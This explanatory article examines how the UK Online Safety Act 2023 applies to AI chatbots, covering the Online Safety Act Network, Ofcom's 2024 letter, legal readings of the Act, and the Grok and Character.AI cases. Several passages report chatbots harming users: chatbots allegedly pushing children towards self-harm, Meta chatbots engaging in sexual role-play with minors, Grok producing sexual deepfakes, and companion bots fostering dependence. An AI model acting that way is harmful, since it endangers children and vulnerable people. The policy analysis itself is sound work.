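# The Online Safety Act Network on AI chatbots and the gaps in the UK's Online Safety Act

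## The network, the Act and Ofcom's letter of November 2024

The Online Safety Act Network is a British civil-society body that examines how the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's main law on illegal and harmful material online, works in practice. Parliament wrote the Act for social media and search engines. Generative AI chatbots, programs that produce text, images or speech in response to prompts, have since come into everyday use, and it is unclear which of them the Act covers. The network counts them among the gaps in the law. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, explained its interpretation in an open letter in November 2024.

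### Where the network comes from

The network grew out of work at Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation. Maeve Walsh, Lorna Woods and William Perrin worked there between 2018 and 2023 on a project to reduce online harm. Walsh had spent 17 years in government and led the team behind the UK Digital Strategy, and Woods is a professor of internet law at the University of Essex. The network says on its *About us* page that the project influenced the design of the Online Safety Bill and won government concessions on fraud, scam advertising and protections for women and girls.

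The Network is not a neutral source on its own leaders, but Sir Jeremy Wright, the Secretary of State responsible when the government produced its white paper on online harms, has supported its main point. In November 2026 he gave evidence to the House of Lords for the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) and recalled that Woods and Perrin had persuaded him to build the law on a duty of care. That model makes companies responsible for finding and reducing the risks that their own services create, instead of giving them a list of rules to follow. Wright argued that any such list in this field goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. On that reasoning, the Act should cope well with a technology its drafters did not have in mind, provided the technology reaches people through a kind of service the Act covers, and that condition causes most of the difficulty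 with chatbots.

After the Bill became law, the network took over keeping campaigners informed and coordinated while Ofcom worked out the detail. The network, directed by Walsh, names Reset, a technology policy non-profit, as its supporter. Woods, now professor emerita, and Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who founded the children's charity 5Rights, each told a House of Commons committee in March 2026 that she advises the network. By then it had more than 80 members, from large national charities to individual academics and campaigners, according to Walsh's slides, *The Online Safety Act*.

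The network works like a specialist policy shop. It keeps a public library of material on the Act, sends out a fortnightly newsletter, tracks relevant legislation in the UK and abroad, and writes legal analyses that members can use in their own consultation responses. It also addresses Parliament directly. The Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee published the network's paper on Ofcom's draft codes for protecting children, *Submission from the Online Safety Act Network* (2025), together with a reply from the government department responsible. In January 2026 the network published a ten-point plan for strengthening the Act, and by March the plan was the subject of a written parliamentary question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

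### What the Act requires

The Act became law on 26 October 2023. It regulates user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornographic content. A user-to-user service is one on which a user may encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared. A search service is or includes a search engine that covers more than one website or database. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library overview, lists social networks, forums and dating apps as user-to-user services, and Google and Bing as search services.

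User-to-user and search services have duties concerning illegal content, meaning content that amounts to a criminal offence the Act covers. According to Walsh, companies must manage and reduce the risk that users will encounter such content, have a system for taking it down swiftly and run a complaints process. For "priority" offences, which include terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud, threats to kill and stalking, they must also reduce the use of the service for committing the offence, minimise how long the content stays up and prevent users from encountering the content. These duties have applied since March 2025.

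A second body of duties concerns children. If children are likely to use a service, its provider must carry out a risk assessment and adopt safety measures, which may include age assurance (checking or estimating how old a user is). How much the provider must do depends on the content:

- Pornography, and content that promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders: the provider must prevent children from encountering it.
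- Bullying, violent content, instructions for dangerous stunts, and abuse or hatred directed at people for protected characteristics such as race or religion: the provider must protect the children whom it puts at risk.
- Any other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children: the same duty to protect applies.

Providers of pornography have their own duty to use "highly effective" age assurance. The children's codes and the age checks on pornography both date from July 2025.

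Ofcom implements the Act by issuing codes of practice, which describe measures a company can take to comply. It can fine companies, or ask a court to order third parties to block access to an offending site or withdraw their services from it. It does not settle individual complaints, though it uses them as evidence. Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027, while Walsh expects it in 2028, citing a legal challenge to the thresholds that determine which large services have additional duties.

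All of these duties apply to services. A company whose software produces a message encouraging a child to self-harm owes them only if it runs a regulated kind of service.

### The cases behind the letter

Chatbots are now in common use, especially among children. According to Ofcom research from November 2026, summarised in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Among users aged 8 to 17, 9% had turned to a chatbot for company or someone to talk to.

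Two years earlier Ofcom was reacting to particular incidents. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Then it was reported that users of Character.AI, an American service on which people design characters for others to talk to, had made chatbots that imitated real people, including two dead British children. The Daily Telegraph reported this first, according to Nation.Cymru's *Ofcom warns online platforms over generative AI tools* (2024). Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, after viewing a great deal of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Brianna Ghey was 16 when two other teenagers murdered her in 2023.

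The danger in the American case was what a long, intimate exchange with a chatbot might do to the user. The bots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey were an affront to the dead and their families, whatever the bots said. Ofcom described the American death without claiming that the chatbot had caused it. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that private lawsuits allege Character.AI's chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, and that the company also faces investigations by US states and by regulators in other countries.

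Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform with an offer of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Character.AI said in the announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that the service would keep running and that the accounts and data of under-18s would not pass to the buyer. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

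### What Ofcom told providers

Ofcom published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) on 8 November 2024 under the name of Lindsey Fussell, then interim group director for online safety. Ofcom presented it as a reminder of what the Act already covered. None of the duties was yet in force, so it was also an advance warning.

Ofcom first explained that a site or app is a user-to-user service if it includes a chatbot and lets users share the text, images or videos the chatbot generates with other users. This includes group chats, where several people talk to the chatbot at once and each can see what it produces for the others. Ofcom added that this applies whether the chatbot is the main feature or a small part of a larger platform.

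Ofcom also treats a service as user-to-user if people can create or upload chatbots and make them available to others. User-made chatbots of this kind were at issue in the Russell and Ghey cases, and the letter expressly mentions tools for creating chatbots that mimic "real and fictional people" and adding them to a library. Its boldest claim is that any text, images or videos such a chatbot creates are themselves user-generated content. The person who designed the character did not write the sentences it later produces for a stranger, and may never see them, yet on Ofcom's reading the Act regulates those sentences as it would a user's post. How well the Act's wording supports that reading is important for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner over many conversations.

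Ofcom's position was stronger on AI-generated material that people post themselves. The same rules apply to a fraudulent deepfake on a social network as to a fraud created by a person, whether the user made the deepfake on that platform or elsewhere.

Under Ofcom's test, a chatbot is also a search service if it enables a search of more than one website or database. This covers AI features that alter or add to the results of an existing search engine, and standalone chatbots that fetch live results from the internet. Ofcom gave the example of a user who asks a health question and receives an answer drawn from medical advice sites and patients' forums.

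Lastly, sites and apps with AI tools that can generate pornographic material must use highly effective age assurance to keep children away from it. According to a footnote in the letter, this duty covers only pornography in image, video or audio form, so purely written sexual role-play would not bring a chatbot within the pornography rules.

Ofcom went on to tell providers what to do. Those running user-to-user or search services should assess the risk of users encountering harmful content, take proportionate measures against it and make reporting easy. From its draft codes Ofcom picked out several measures as relevant to generative AI:

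- a named person who is accountable for compliance
- content moderation that takes illegal posts down quickly and protects children from harmful material
- adequate resources and training for the moderators
- highly effective age assurance where a platform allows the most harmful kinds of content
- reporting and complaints processes that are easy to find and use

Ofcom set mid-March 2025 as the deadline for the first illegal-harms risk assessments, urged companies to start preparing immediately and warned that it was ready to impose fines. Nation.Cymru noted that these could reach billions of pounds for the biggest sites.

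Most of these measures suit a service that hosts posts. Moderators can remove a character from a library if it imitates a dead child, but they have much less to act on when the harm builds up over weeks in a private exchange with software that composes its replies as it goes. Woods made a related criticism of Ofcom's codes in her evidence to the Lords in November 2026, though she was speaking about the regime in general, not chatbots. She said the codes concentrate on what the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age verification, and admitted she had expected the regulator to go further without explicit direction.

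### The chatbots outside the Act

In the letter, Ofcom listed what the Act covers but did not identify any chatbot that falls outside it. In April 2025 Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity founded in Molly Russell's memory, called Ofcom's response to the risks "muddled and confused". He was responding to a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's chatbots would engage in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products. Burrows said that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the Act's illegal-content duties at all, and that it should "stop dodging the question" if there were loopholes, as The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) reported.

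Taken literally, the complaint was overstated, because Ofcom had said the previous November that services have duties under the Act if they let users share chatbot output or make their own chatbots. But it had not addressed a user's private conversation with a company's own chatbot, which is how people ordinarily use an assistant such as ChatGPT.

Ofcom answered the charity indirectly that same week, in evidence to MPs. Mark Bunting, its director for online safety strategy delivery, appeared on 29 April before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). He stressed that the Act is technology-neutral, so AI-generated content that is illegal or harmful to children is treated like any other such content. But he conceded that the legal position was unclear or complex in places. He said the Act covered character services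 in some circumstances but not necessarily all, and that merely chatting with a chatbot was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act". Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, asked him to confirm that large language models, the systems underlying ChatGPT and its rivals, fall into none of the categories the Act defines. He did, adding that the Act would cover their output where someone shares it, and he agreed when she said this seemed "a large gap".

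That was much more candid than the letter, and it supports Burrows's suspicion that there was a loophole to discuss. But it still gave providers only a "probably". In November 2025, Bunting described Ofcom's approach to chatbots such as ChatGPT as "case by case", as Figueiredo (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex.

In *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer for the general public published on 18 December, Ofcom said that a chatbot is not regulated if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

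If a company writes a companion chatbot's character itself, each user talks to the chatbot alone, and it neither consults the web nor produces pornography, the provider has no duty under the Act to assess risks, check ages or offer a way of reporting harm, however badly a conversation goes. If the company adds a function that searches several websites, it becomes the provider of a search service, even though the conversations may be no more dangerous than before. Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how the service is built, which is a poor proxy for the danger that the American case suggested.

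Ofcom said in the explainer that it could act only on harms the Act covers, and that any change to its powers was for government and Parliament. The network finds fault with both the law and the regulator. In slides from March 2026, Walsh listed AI chatbots among the Act's "emerging gaps", alongside Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In the same list she criticised Ofcom's "narrow, cautious approach" to risk assessments and codes. A less cautious Ofcom could ask more of the services it already regulates, but it would need new legislation to write a code for chatbots that the Act's definitions exclude. Parliament took up such legislation in 2026.

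## When a chatbot counts as a user-to-user service

Much of the argument about companion chatbots depends on section 3 of the Act, which defines a user-to-user service as one through which a user may encounter another user's content. The encounter only has to be possible. According to *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, it does not matter whether the other user meant to share the content or whether anyone else ever saw it.

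A chatbot service counts as a user-to-user service only if another user can encounter the content. What the provider must then do depends on whether a user generated that content, because the safety duties on user-to-user services apply only to user-generated content.

### Who generated the content

Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) defines user-generated content by two conditions, and both must hold. A user must have generated the content on the service, or uploaded or shared it there, and another user must be able to encounter it by means of the service. The section also contains rules on automation:

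- Under section 55(4)(a), content still counts as a user's if the user generated, uploaded or shared it with software or an automated tool that the user "applied".
- Under section 55(4)(b), a bot is itself a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the provider nor anyone acting for the provider controls it.
- Under section 55(7), "provider content" is whatever the provider publishes on its own service, including through an automated tool that it applies or makes available there. Content that qualifies as user-generated cannot also be provider content.

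Taylor Wessing takes the word "applied" in the first rule to mean that a user need not own or control the tool. On that reading, if a shop connects an outside supplier's customer-service chatbot to its social media account, the chatbot's replies are the shop's user-generated content.

The Act exempts some services that would otherwise qualify, including those on which users can communicate only by commenting on or reviewing the provider's own content. A company that wrote all its own chatbot characters and let customers only review them would probably remain outside the user-to-user rules, even though customers could read each other's reviews.

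The network also tied duties to content in *A guide to the OSA and its implementation* (2025), explaining that illegal content on a service triggers the illegal-content duties. It attributed many of the regime's problems to Ofcom's narrow interpretation, which it said the government could correct with targeted amendments, but it thought other gaps needed fuller policy work and legislation. The gaps it listed included online hate and disinformation after the Southport riots of 2024 and the need for stronger protection for children, but not yet chatbots. Walsh's March 2026 slides did include chatbots, both among the Act's emerging gaps and among the gaps that affect children, which suggests that the network sees the problem with chatbots chiefly as a defect in the law. Neither the guide nor the slides apply section 3 to particular kinds of chatbot, but Ofcom, law firms and academics have published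 readings that do.

### Six kinds of chatbot use

The results depend on who controls the chatbot and who can see what it produces.

| Arrangement | Can another user encounter the content? | Is the chatbot's output user-generated? |
|---|---|---|
| A user posts chatbot output on a social network | Yes | Yes |
| A group chat includes a chatbot | Yes | Yes, if a participant prompts it |
| Users publish characters in a library (Character.AI, GirlfriendGPT) | Yes, at least the characters | Disputed for private chats |
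| A companion talks to one person (Replika) | No | No |
| A social network runs its own chatbot | Yes, on the wider service | Probably not, unless a user shares it |
| Private chats become public (Meta AI) | Yes | Unclear for the chatbot's side |

The clearest case is a person who asks a chatbot for a picture and posts it on a social network. That person has used an automated tool and shared what it made. Taylor Wessing adds that if the picture might harm children, the legal question is how it affects them, not who or what created it. The duties fall on the social network. The chatbot's provider does not start running a user-to-user service merely because customers copy its output elsewhere, since other people then encounter the material through a different service.

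In a group chat, one of the examples in Ofcom's 2024 letter, the chatbot and its audience are on the same service, and a participant who prompts the chatbot is applying a tool. A chatbot that joins in unprompted is harder to classify because no participant has obviously applied it. The participants' own messages would still make the service user-to-user, but the provider could argue that the chatbot's unprompted messages were provider content.

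Character.AI and GirlfriendGPT let users design characters and share them with others. Taylor Wessing concludes that this sharing seems to make the platform a user-to-user service. A government minister gave the same view of services with user-made chatbots in August 2025, in a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A character's name, picture and description are content that one user uploads and others come across. If the description promotes self-harm, the platform has user-generated content to deal with before anyone chats with the character.

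Ofcom is already investigating a generative AI service under a user-to-user duty. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which provides Joi.com, as part of a wider programme on age checks in the adult sector. According to *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a note by the law firm Katten, the case concerns whether Novi assessed if children were likely to use the service and whether it used highly effective age assurance to keep them from pornography. Ofcom is pursuing the second point under section 12, which applies to user-to-user services, so it must regard Joi.com as one.

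Replika gives each customer an AI companion, and customers do not meet one another. The law firm Taylor Wessing compares it to a video game in which players never encounter other players, and concludes that it is not a user-to-user service. CMS, another law firm, says only that apps like Replika "may not be covered". Treating the companion as a second user would not make Replika a user-to-user service, because the rule that makes some bots users applies to the definition of user-generated content. Even if that rule extended to the definition of a user-to-user service in section 3, it would exclude a bot that the provider controls. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, told MPs she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with AI tools, but the user-to-user rules probably don't cover Replika, which is built for relationships.

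Meta, by contrast, clearly runs user-to-user services, and it has put its own chatbots on them. Instagram and Messenger fall within the Act because people use them to contact each other, whatever the chatbots do. The chatbots' messages are a separate question, because Meta controls the accounts that send them.

A private conversation's status can also change when it is made public. Taylor Wessing gives the example of Meta making public people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Once other users could encounter those exchanges, the answer to the first question changed, whether or not the people concerned had expected privacy. Taylor Wessing leaves open which parts became regulated content. What people typed is easier to classify than the assistant's replies, which could count as the product of a tool that those people used or as the provider's own material.

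### A regulated service whose chatbot triggers no duty

Taylor Wessing points out that sections 59(14) and 60(6) limit user-to-user services' duties on illegal content and the protection of children to regulated user-generated content. Messages from an account the provider controls are not user-generated, whether software or an employee writes them.

Suppose a 13-year-old on a social network receives a message that encourages self-harm. The provider has a duty to prevent the child from seeing it if another user sent it, but probably has no such duty under the user-to-user rules if its own chatbot wrote it in a private chat. This is strange, because a company has far more control over its own chatbot than over what strangers post. Taylor Wessing suggests that the chatbot might still belong in the company's risk assessment. But the assessment must address only risks from user-generated content,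 so the company could record the chatbot there and still have no duty to change what it produces.

Cody Rei-Anderson, a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) that the Act makes more sense as a law about spreading other people's material. The argument rests on the wording of the risk-assessment duties, which require a provider to consider the algorithms its service uses and how easily, quickly and widely content may be "disseminated". The Act uses the word "algorithm" 22 times without defining it, so the term could conceivably include the language model behind a chatbot. But Rei-Anderson thinks the reference to dissemination points towards the systems that choose which posts people see. A chatbot's private reply goes to one person, and it becomes the kind of content the Act was written for if the user later posts it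 for others.

### What a shared character says in private

Rei-Anderson questions the claim in Ofcom's 2024 letter that everything a user-made chatbot produces is user-generated content. Section 55 requires that another user be able to encounter the content, but when someone chats alone with a character, only that person sees the replies. If that person counts as the user who generated the replies, because they typed the prompts, there is no other user to encounter them. Rei-Anderson concludes that content which stays within such a chat would probably not qualify. Ofcom's footnote to the letter also includes the condition that other users can encounter the content.

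The character may count as a second user in the conversation. Under section 55(4)(b), a bot that the provider does not control is a user if it interacts with user-generated content. On that view, the character generates its replies directly on the service and the person reading them is the other user who encounters them, so it does not matter that nobody else can see the chat.

This is a respectable argument, but it has two weak points. First, the character's designer writes its personality, but the company typically runs the underlying model, sets hidden instructions and may filter the replies. A provider could therefore escape the duty by claiming that it controls the bot. Second, the argument is circular if it relies on the messages a person types to the character. These are the obvious user-generated content for the character to interact with, but in a private chat they qualify only if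 another user may encounter them, and the only other possible user is the character itself. The argument has to start from some other content, perhaps the description that the designer uploaded for everyone to see, or a group chat in which the character also takes part.

Ofcom could avoid this circular reasoning by relying on section 55(4)(a) instead. The designer would be the user who applied an automated tool, and the stranger who talks to the character would be the other user. But this stretches the meaning of "applied", since the designer may have set the character up months before and takes no part in the conversation.

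Ofcom's later statements have made its position harder to defend. In a note to an update on its investigation of X, Ofcom (2026) said that Part 3 of the Act, which contains the user-to-user and search duties, does not cover one-to-one exchanges between a user and a chatbot that involve no internet search and no sharing with other users. The note makes no exception for chatbots made by users. Read literally, it takes back much of the 2024 claim, although Ofcom's December 2025 explainer had still referred readers to the letter for a fuller account.

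Under Rei-Anderson's reading, Character.AI has to deal with harmful character descriptions but not with what a character tells a child over several weeks, which is where most of the danger of a companion chatbot lies. Under Ofcom's 2024 reading, the provider has duties over those conversations too, though Rei-Anderson warns that a duty to monitor individual conversations could compromise users' privacy. Ofcom read section 55 about as widely as its wording allows in 2024, so the network's general complaint that Ofcom reads the Act narrowly does not apply here.

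### Grok on X and Grok on its own

Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, is available through an account on the social network X and as a standalone service. Around the start of 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using the account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X then said it had introduced measures against such images. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

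X is a user-to-user service, and other users could see the images there. Section 55 also suggests why the images count as user-generated even though Grok produced them: a person who asks the account for a picture applies an automated tool. X could not easily object that the tool was its own, since user-generated content cannot be provider content. Ofcom was investigating whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of the images spreading and had removed them quickly. According to Katten, Ofcom was also examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before introducing or modifying the Grok feature, because a provider must update its assessment before any significant change to its service.

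Someone using standalone Grok could request the same picture and receive it privately. Ofcom explained on 3 February that chatbot images made without an internet search fall within the Act only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. It was therefore "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok in this case. Ofcom could still apply the pornography rules, and it continued to question xAI and considered whether to investigate its age checks. Those checks protect children from seeing pornography but do not protect the person whose face appears in it.

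Other laws reach further than the Act. From 6 February it became unlawful to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, so a person using standalone Grok could commit an offence even though Ofcom had no power over xAI for producing the image. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Rei-Anderson takes these other laws as a reason not to rush into extending the Act to a technology its duties do not suit.

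Ofcom's case against X has moved slowly. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation, records that in February Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would study X and Grok using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), taken on 20 October, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, said that until it began investigating, Ofcom did not know what Grok had done to produce nude images. He added that Ofcom would not give up when it reached the limits of the Act, and might ask the government for more powers.

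Six days before that hearing, Ofcom had narrowed the investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that, under specific conditions, some accounts without age verification could reach pornography behind X's age gates. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom stopped pursuing X's duties to protect children for the time being, without making a finding. Ofcom is still examining X's duties on illegal content, including risk assessment, removal and complaints.

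The case was still open at the start of December 2026. Ofcom had not announced a provisional finding against X, but had said it aimed to publish another update by the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. That finding would cover what X did about images on its social network, and would not give Ofcom power over images people create privately with standalone Grok.

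## Search functions, illegal content and harms the Act does not name

A standalone chatbot that does not let its users interact with one another is not a user-to-user service, but it may still be a search service. Under section 229 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a search engine includes any service or function that lets a person search some or, in principle, all websites or databases. A tool that searches only one website or database does not count.

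Taylor Wessing calls this definition "somewhat circular", because it amounts to saying that a search engine lets people search. The drafters seem to have wanted mainly to distinguish Google from the search box on a shop's website, which did not require a definition of searching. The omission matters for chatbots, because someone who types a question and reads an answer may not have searched anything.

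### When a chatbot is a search engine

When someone asks a chatbot about the side effects of an antidepressant, it may answer from its training data alone. The developer may have trained the model on an enormous number of web pages, but the model does not look through them when it replies. It generates the answer from numerical values adjusted during training. This is hard to call a search of several websites, and Ofcom's 2025 explainer focuses on what the chatbot searches when it responds. In November 2025, a written question in the House of Lords asked how the Act's safety measures apply to chatbot conversations in which no search has taken place. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the Act regulates chatbots that let users share content with one another and chatbots that search live websites, according to Parallel Parliament. Her reply implies that the Act does not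 cover the conversations in the question.

Ofcom's 2024 letter treats a chatbot that fetches live results from the web as a search service, and Taylor Wessing agrees that ChatGPT's search function could be a search engine under the Act. Rei-Anderson points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have all been able to search the web for some time. The Act therefore probably covers some of the best-known assistants as search services, although many of their users would not think of them as search engines.

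In a letter to ministers, *Consultation on "Growing up in the online world"* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that the Act does not cover chatbots "using closed databases" and called for amendments. Taken literally, this is too broad, because section 229 excludes a search of just one database. A chatbot that searches two or more would seem to be covered by the Act, even if the public cannot access any of them. The committee is right about chatbots that rely on a single database.

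A chatbot may also send a query to another company's search engine and write a reply from the results. According to Ofcom's *Regulation checker*, an online guide for businesses, the duties fall on the provider that controls the service. Taylor Wessing leaves open whether the chatbot company has enough control over the search to be that provider or is merely a user of someone else's search engine.

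The search company decides which pages its index holds and how to rank them. The chatbot company decides when to search and how to word the query, and it produces the only text the person sees. Its control is more useful for safety because it can block a dangerous reply and may know that the person is a child, while the search company may receive only a query. If the chatbot company counted only as a user of the search service, nobody would have a duty over the finished answer. That is a good practical reason for Ofcom to treat the chatbot company as the provider, but it does not prove that the Act's wording allows this.

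Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an update of the Taylor Wessing analysis, still described these questions as largely unanswered in May 2026. A speaker in the House of Lords, supporting an amendment meant to settle the matter, complained that companies have taken advantage of the doubt, with some arguing that generative AI is a search service and others arguing that it is not (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

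### The search and the rest of the conversation

Adding a search function does not necessarily bring the whole chatbot under the search duties. According to Ofcom's checker, duties may apply to all of a service or only to the parts in scope. For a user-to-user service that includes a search engine, the *Online Safety Act 2023* imposes the search duties "in relation to the search engine", which suggests that they do not cover the whole service.

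The duties on illegal content apply to what people may encounter in search results. Section 57 defines search results as content presented to a user "by operation of the search engine" in response to the user's search request. Taylor Wessing stresses that this is not limited to material copied from third parties. Search has no equivalent of the rule that limits the user-to-user duties to user-generated content, so a summary written by the provider's own software can be a search result. A social network probably has no duty over a reply that its chatbot gives a child from its model alone, but it may have one over the same reply if the chatbot searches several websites first.

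Rei-Anderson reads section 57 more narrowly, so that the search duties cover only the material the chatbot finds. They may not cover even that, because it is unclear whether a search the chatbot runs on a person's behalf is a request "made by the user". Someone who types "find me a support group in Leeds" has plainly made a search request, but it is not obvious that someone who writes "I can't face tomorrow" has made one, even if the chatbot searches the web before replying.

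The two readings give different results when a chatbot finds a responsible medical page and turns it into dangerous advice. The provider has to deal with that advice if the written answer counts, but not if only the page does. Taylor Wessing's reading fits the definition better, since the answer is what the service presents to the user. It is also consistent with Ofcom's view that the Act covers AI tools which alter or add to search results. Providers of search services must also assess "risks presented by algorithms used by the service". If a language model is such an algorithm, the assessment should cover the risk that it distorts its sources.

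Neither reading covers a reply that the chatbot writes without searching. In a single conversation, it might search before one answer but not before the next. The provider would then have search duties for the first answer but not the second, though the user may not notice any difference.

### Conflicting answers to MPs

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard from the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, on the same morning in April 2025 that Mark Bunting of Ofcom conceded the gap over ChatGPT. She told MPs the government thought the Act "does cover generative AI", because Parliament had designed it to be technology-neutral. When Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, asked how, Jones talked about identifying posts wherever they originate. Onwurah replied that her concern was services such as ChatGPT, and Jones accepted that a service has to meet the Act's definitions. Talitha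 Rowland, a senior official in the minister's department, then listed the routes to coverage in Ofcom's letter (sharing, search and pornography) and conceded that the coverage was "not totally comprehensive".

Much of this conflict arose because the witnesses were answering different questions. Jones was thinking of AI-generated posts on social networks, which Bunting also said the Act covers, but the minister's answer made the Act sound broader than it is. Bunting's answer about ChatGPT made it sound narrower by leaving out search, which Ofcom's letter had included less than six months earlier.

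Onwurah later told the House of Commons that ministers and Ofcom had given her committee conflicting evidence, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*. In its July 2025 report, the committee called the Act "already out of date" for failing to deal adequately with generative AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

Figueiredo reported that Ofcom had admitted by November 2025 that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupy a grey area. That month, Bunting called Ofcom's approach "case by case". The description is fair, because how the law applies depends on what a service can do. But this approach is little help to a company deciding whether it must carry out a risk assessment before launching a product, or to a parent who wants to know whether anyone regulates the product afterwards.

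Parliament was also unclear about which chatbots the Act covers. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, the Conservative peer Lord Bethell thanks the Home Office minister Lord Hanson of Flint for the reassurance that "all chatbots are captured" by the Act, and asks for Ofcom to confirm it in writing. That confirmation would have contradicted Ofcom's December 2025 explainer, which describes chatbots that the Act does not regulate.

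### Whose intention counts

When a chatbot's output comes under the Act, the provider must decide whether it is illegal content. Content is illegal only if it amounts to an offence, and most offences require intent or knowledge. Under section 59(12), the Act's references to conduct do not prevent bot-generated material from amounting to an offence. Taylor Wessing points out that this covers the action but not the state of mind behind it. Section 192(6) requires the provider to consider whether it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence, including the mental element, is present, and whether a defence might succeed.

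The offence of encouraging serious self-harm requires a person to intend the encouragement. For example, a 19-year-old could tell a chatbot with live search that she wants to hurt herself. The chatbot then finds a forum where a member is urging others to do so, and paraphrases the encouragement in its reply. This example assumes that the reply counts as a search result.

Under section 59(12), the reply can be illegal content even though software wrote it. Its words could encourage self-harm, but section 192(6) requires the provider to have grounds to infer that somebody intended them to. The forum member may well have intended this, so the original post may be illegal content. The language model has no intention of the kind criminal law recognises, and the company presumably did not want its product to give such an answer. The 19-year-old cannot be the offender because the offence concerns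 the self-harm of another person. The provider might therefore have to act on the forum post but not on its own chatbot's paraphrase of it.

The result could change if a person had planned the chatbot's words. Taylor Wessing suggests that it is easier to ascribe intent when a chatbot follows fixed rules than when it uses AI and its replies are less predictable. Similarly, if someone instructs a character they designed to push people towards self-harm, those instructions are good evidence of the designer's intent. A company that did not intend harm and could not predict its chatbot's output is in a stronger legal position, even though unpredictability is part of the danger.

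Forbes Solicitors' *Encouraging self-harm online* asks whether designing, or failing to control, a chatbot that urges suicide could be a crime. Failing to control a product sounds more like carelessness than intent, so it would be difficult to prosecute under an offence that requires intent.

Intent is hard to judge even when a person wrote the message. The Act created an offence of sending false communications with intent to cause harm, and Onwurah told Bunting that a court had acquitted one defendant because intent is difficult to prove. Providers need only reasonable grounds to infer intent, a lower standard than a criminal court requires. Bunting still accepted that such messages would not be easy for companies to identify, and another MP said that some platforms did not understand what Ofcom wanted from them.

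*The Bypass Strategy* (2024), an academic article on the Act, argues that the law and Ofcom's guidance encourage platforms to avoid these judgements by adopting rules broader than the criminal law. A chatbot company can do the same by training its model to refuse any encouragement of self-harm, regardless of who might have intended it. Many companies have their own reasons to do this, but the Act gives them an incentive only if it regulates their service.

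The problem is smaller for some kinds of material. Bunting told MPs that AI-generated sexual abuse images of children are illegal, and a company can recognise such an image without having to judge the model's intent. Intent also does not matter for content harmful to children, because the test is the content's effect. If the 19-year-old in the example were 13, the reply would qualify because it encourages self-harm. According to Taylor Wessing, a warning that the chatbot may be inaccurate would not satisfy the provider's duties, which include checking ages where this kind of content is present. The 19-year-old has no equivalent protection.

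### Harm without harmful content

Even the rules for children are based on content, and Rei-Anderson notes that chatbots may do harm without producing anything illegal or harmful in itself. A companion chatbot might tell a lonely teenager every evening that it has missed him and that nobody else understands him as well. No single message would fit any of the Act's named categories. The danger comes from the repetition and the hours he spends with the chatbot instead of other people.

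Woods made a similar point in April 2026 when she criticised a government plan to add chatbot rules through a bill on crime and policing. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports her view that such rules would have to relate to illegal activity, whereas the problems with chatbots are wider and involve mental health and addiction. She said the result would be "a partial solution". Her reasoning also applies to the illegal-content duties already in the Act, because a company could remove every illegal message from a companion chatbot and still leave a user just as dependent on it.

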